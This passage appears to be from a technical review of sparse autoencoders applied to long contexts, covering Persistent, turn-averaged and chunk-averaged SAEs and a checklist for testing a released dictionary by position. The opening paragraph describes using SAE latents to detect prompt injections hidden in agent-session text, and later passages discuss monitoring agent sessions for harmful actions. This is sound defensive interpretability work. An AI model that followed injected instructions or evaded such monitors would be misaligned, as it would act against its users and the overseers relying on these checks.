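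One experiment used Persistent SAEs beyond their 256-token training length to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. The researchers ran Gemma 2 2B on records of another model's agent sessions, trained a classifier on the SAE latents at the end of each injected passage, and tested the same classifier up to 350 tokens later. Accuracy fell toward chance with the ordinary latents, while the slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's latents kept a clearer signal.

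This result is useful for monitoring, but it tests classification, not reconstruction. The carried state probably doesn't explain the whole result. The paper's examples of slow Gemma latents have λ between 0.77 and 0.92, and even at 0.92 practically none of the carried state remains after 350 tokens. The researchers suggest that the same latents also become active again because Gemma still represents the injection. If so, much of the memory comes from the language model.

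Long training sequences are harder to use with Persistent SAEs and Temporal Feature Analysis, because both methods need consecutive tokens. The Persistent SAE's batches held about 2,048 tokens, or eight passages of 256. A single 32,768-token sequence would be 16 times the size of such a batch, and all its vectors would come from one document.

### Averaging over a turn

Averaging reduces the amount of data much more. Turn-averaged SAEs, which Der and colleagues introduced in June 2026, reconstruct one vector per conversation turn:

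$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t.$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the turn. The SAE is unchanged. Averaging removes much of the information specific to single words and keeps what many tokens share, such as the topic or tone. A turn gets about 128 active latents whether it has 100 tokens or 10,000.

Turn-averaged SAEs were trained on activations averaged over each turn of conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, where the average turn had about 170 tokens. Their normalized error on these averages was 0.097, compared with 0.355 for an ordinary token-level SAE. On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE's error was 1.8, worse than outputting zeros. An SAE trained on one kind of input therefore works poorly on the other, even though the vectors have the same size and come from the same layer.

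Averaging activations over a turn doesn't necessarily protect against changes that come with length. Suppose a token's activation has three perpendicular parts with squared lengths of 90 for the specific word, 8 for the topic and 2 for a shift shared by all late tokens, so the shift is 2% of the total. Averaging 500 tokens whose word-specific parts are independent shrinks those parts to 90/500 = 0.18 but leaves the topic and the shift unchanged, so the shift becomes about 20% of the total. If long context moves many activations in the same direction, a turn-averaged SAE could be more exposed to this shift than an ordinary one.

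Der and colleagues tried their dictionaries on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens from LongBench v2, a benchmark for long-context models. These documents were about 150 times the length of the average training example, and each became a single vector. The turn-averaged latents included macroeconomics for a 26,920-token investment report and 3D graphics for a 30,023-token paper on drawing grass in computer graphics. The token-level SAE had no equivalent among its top latents for either document.

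They describe only those two documents, chosen from about 50, and give no reconstruction error for the long documents. The examples show that the method can produce a sensible summary at this length, but not how often it does. The token-level list may be a weak comparison because it ranks latents by total activation over the whole document, which favors latents that are active almost everywhere.

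### What averaging loses

Averaging dilutes brief events here, as it did for the probes described earlier. In a 30,000-token turn, the latent for a 20-token event is unlikely to be among the 128 largest, so averaging over a whole agent session would be a poor way to find a single harmful action.

Der and colleagues' evaluation shows a similar loss of detail. They gave a language model the descriptions of a turn's latents and asked it to pick the right turn from ten. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with token-level latents ranked by their maximum activation, and 73.9% with turn-averaged latents. The turn-averaged descriptions covered the turn's general characteristics better, winning 87.9% of comparisons on average. But that win rate depends on the judge. Supplying the start of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format, lowered the win rate from 83% to 49% with one judge model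 but raised it from 63% to 83% with another.

A nested SAE learns to use all its latents to reconstruct individual tokens and half of them to reconstruct turn averages. Its error was 0.167 on tokens, compared with 0.162 for an ordinary SAE, and 0.116 on turn averages. Because it keeps token-level detail with only slightly higher error, it seems a better starting point for long agent sessions than averaging alone.

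### Averaging over chunks

Averaging over fewer tokens also preserves more detail. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) trained SAEs on chunks of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens from Qwen3.5-9B-Base. It compared three training targets using neighboring chunks *A* and *B* from the same document, with average activations $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$.

- **Mean-Chunk** encodes $\mu_A$ and reconstructs it, as a turn-averaged SAE does.
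- **Cross-Chunk** encodes $\mu_A$ and predicts $\mu_B$, then does the same in reverse. Its loss is the average of the two squared errors.
- **Joint-Chunk** encodes $\mu_A$ once, reconstructs it with all latents and predicts $\mu_B$ with half of them.

Mean-Chunk explained 93.8% of the variance in chunk averages. In a random sample of 1,000 latents, 34.8% represented a general concept instead of a surface pattern, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. When Wang and colleagues rewrote reasoning passages to remove cues such as "wait", Mean-Chunk detected 66% of passages in which a plan changes direction, while the token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%. This addresses one reason a latent might stop working late in a trace, which is that the wording changes.

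Cross-Chunk was best at finding another passage from the same document when the two passages shared few words. The right passage was among its top five results 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. But its training favors discarding information that doesn't help predict the neighboring chunk, so it is a particularly bad choice for detecting isolated events.

Qwen processed every chunk separately, with positions restarting each time, and no token had more than 511 tokens before it. The varied lengths therefore don't test the mixed-length remedy, and the study doesn't show what happens to a chunk that comes after 20,000 tokens of context.

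A researcher can apply such a dictionary to a 50,000-token trace in two ways. Running the model on 98 separate 512-token chunks keeps the activations close to the training data but removes the earlier context. Running it on the whole trace and then averaging each chunk keeps the context but may produce averages unlike those in the training data. The better solution would be to train on chunk averages from long sequences. A 32,768-token sequence produces only 64 of these vectors, so storage would no longer be much of an obstacle, though running the language model would take as much compute as before.

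### How to check a released dictionary

Someone using a released SAE usually can't retrain it, but they can find out where it works. The following check needs only the model, the SAE and a few dozen texts of the kind they want to study.

1. **Find the training length.** Look for the context size in the SAE's configuration file or documentation. The length of the evaluation texts may be different. Also check whether the developers packed documents together, and which tokens they left out. If the length isn't available, start with the assumption that only the first hundred or so positions are safe.

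2. **Plot error by position on the target text.** Run the model on complete traces, without cutting them, and record the squared error, the variance and L0. Use only traces that reach the last position on the plot, because otherwise the late average comes from a different set of texts. Grouping positions into bands that double in width reduces noise. To measure delta loss, replace activations in one band at a time, so that errors from earlier bands don't add to it.

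Tokens with enormous activations can make the error seem to rise or fall along the text if they are unevenly distributed, because removing them can raise or lower the FVU. For one Qwen dictionary in Delisle and Tan's tests, removing them raised the FVU from 0.23 to 0.33. Plotting the results with and without these tokens can help reveal this effect.

3. **Compare the same passage early and late.** Put a passage after a short prefix that keeps it within the training length, and then after a long one. Repeat this with several passages and prefixes. Some latents should change, because the earlier text can alter what a passage means. Comparing two different short prefixes shows how much change to expect. Suppose that 45 of 50 active latents stay the same between two 300-token prefixes, but only 30 do when the prefix has 20,000 tokens. Length is then a likely cause of the extra changes, and the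 reconstruction error may not reveal them.

For any latent that matters to the conclusions, it also helps to collect passages that should activate it and passages that shouldn't, then count the misses and false activations at both positions.

4. **Report the range in which the results hold.** Choose the limits before looking at the results. For example, a researcher might accept up to 20% more error than within the training length, and require the key latent to detect at least 90% as many true cases as it does early on. The report should then give the training length, the type of text, the last position that met both limits and the number of texts tested. If a dictionary trained on 1,024 tokens passes up to position 16,000 on coding sessions, that result covers coding sessions up to 16,000 tokens. It doesn't cover the remaining 34,000 tokens of a longer session, or other kinds of text.
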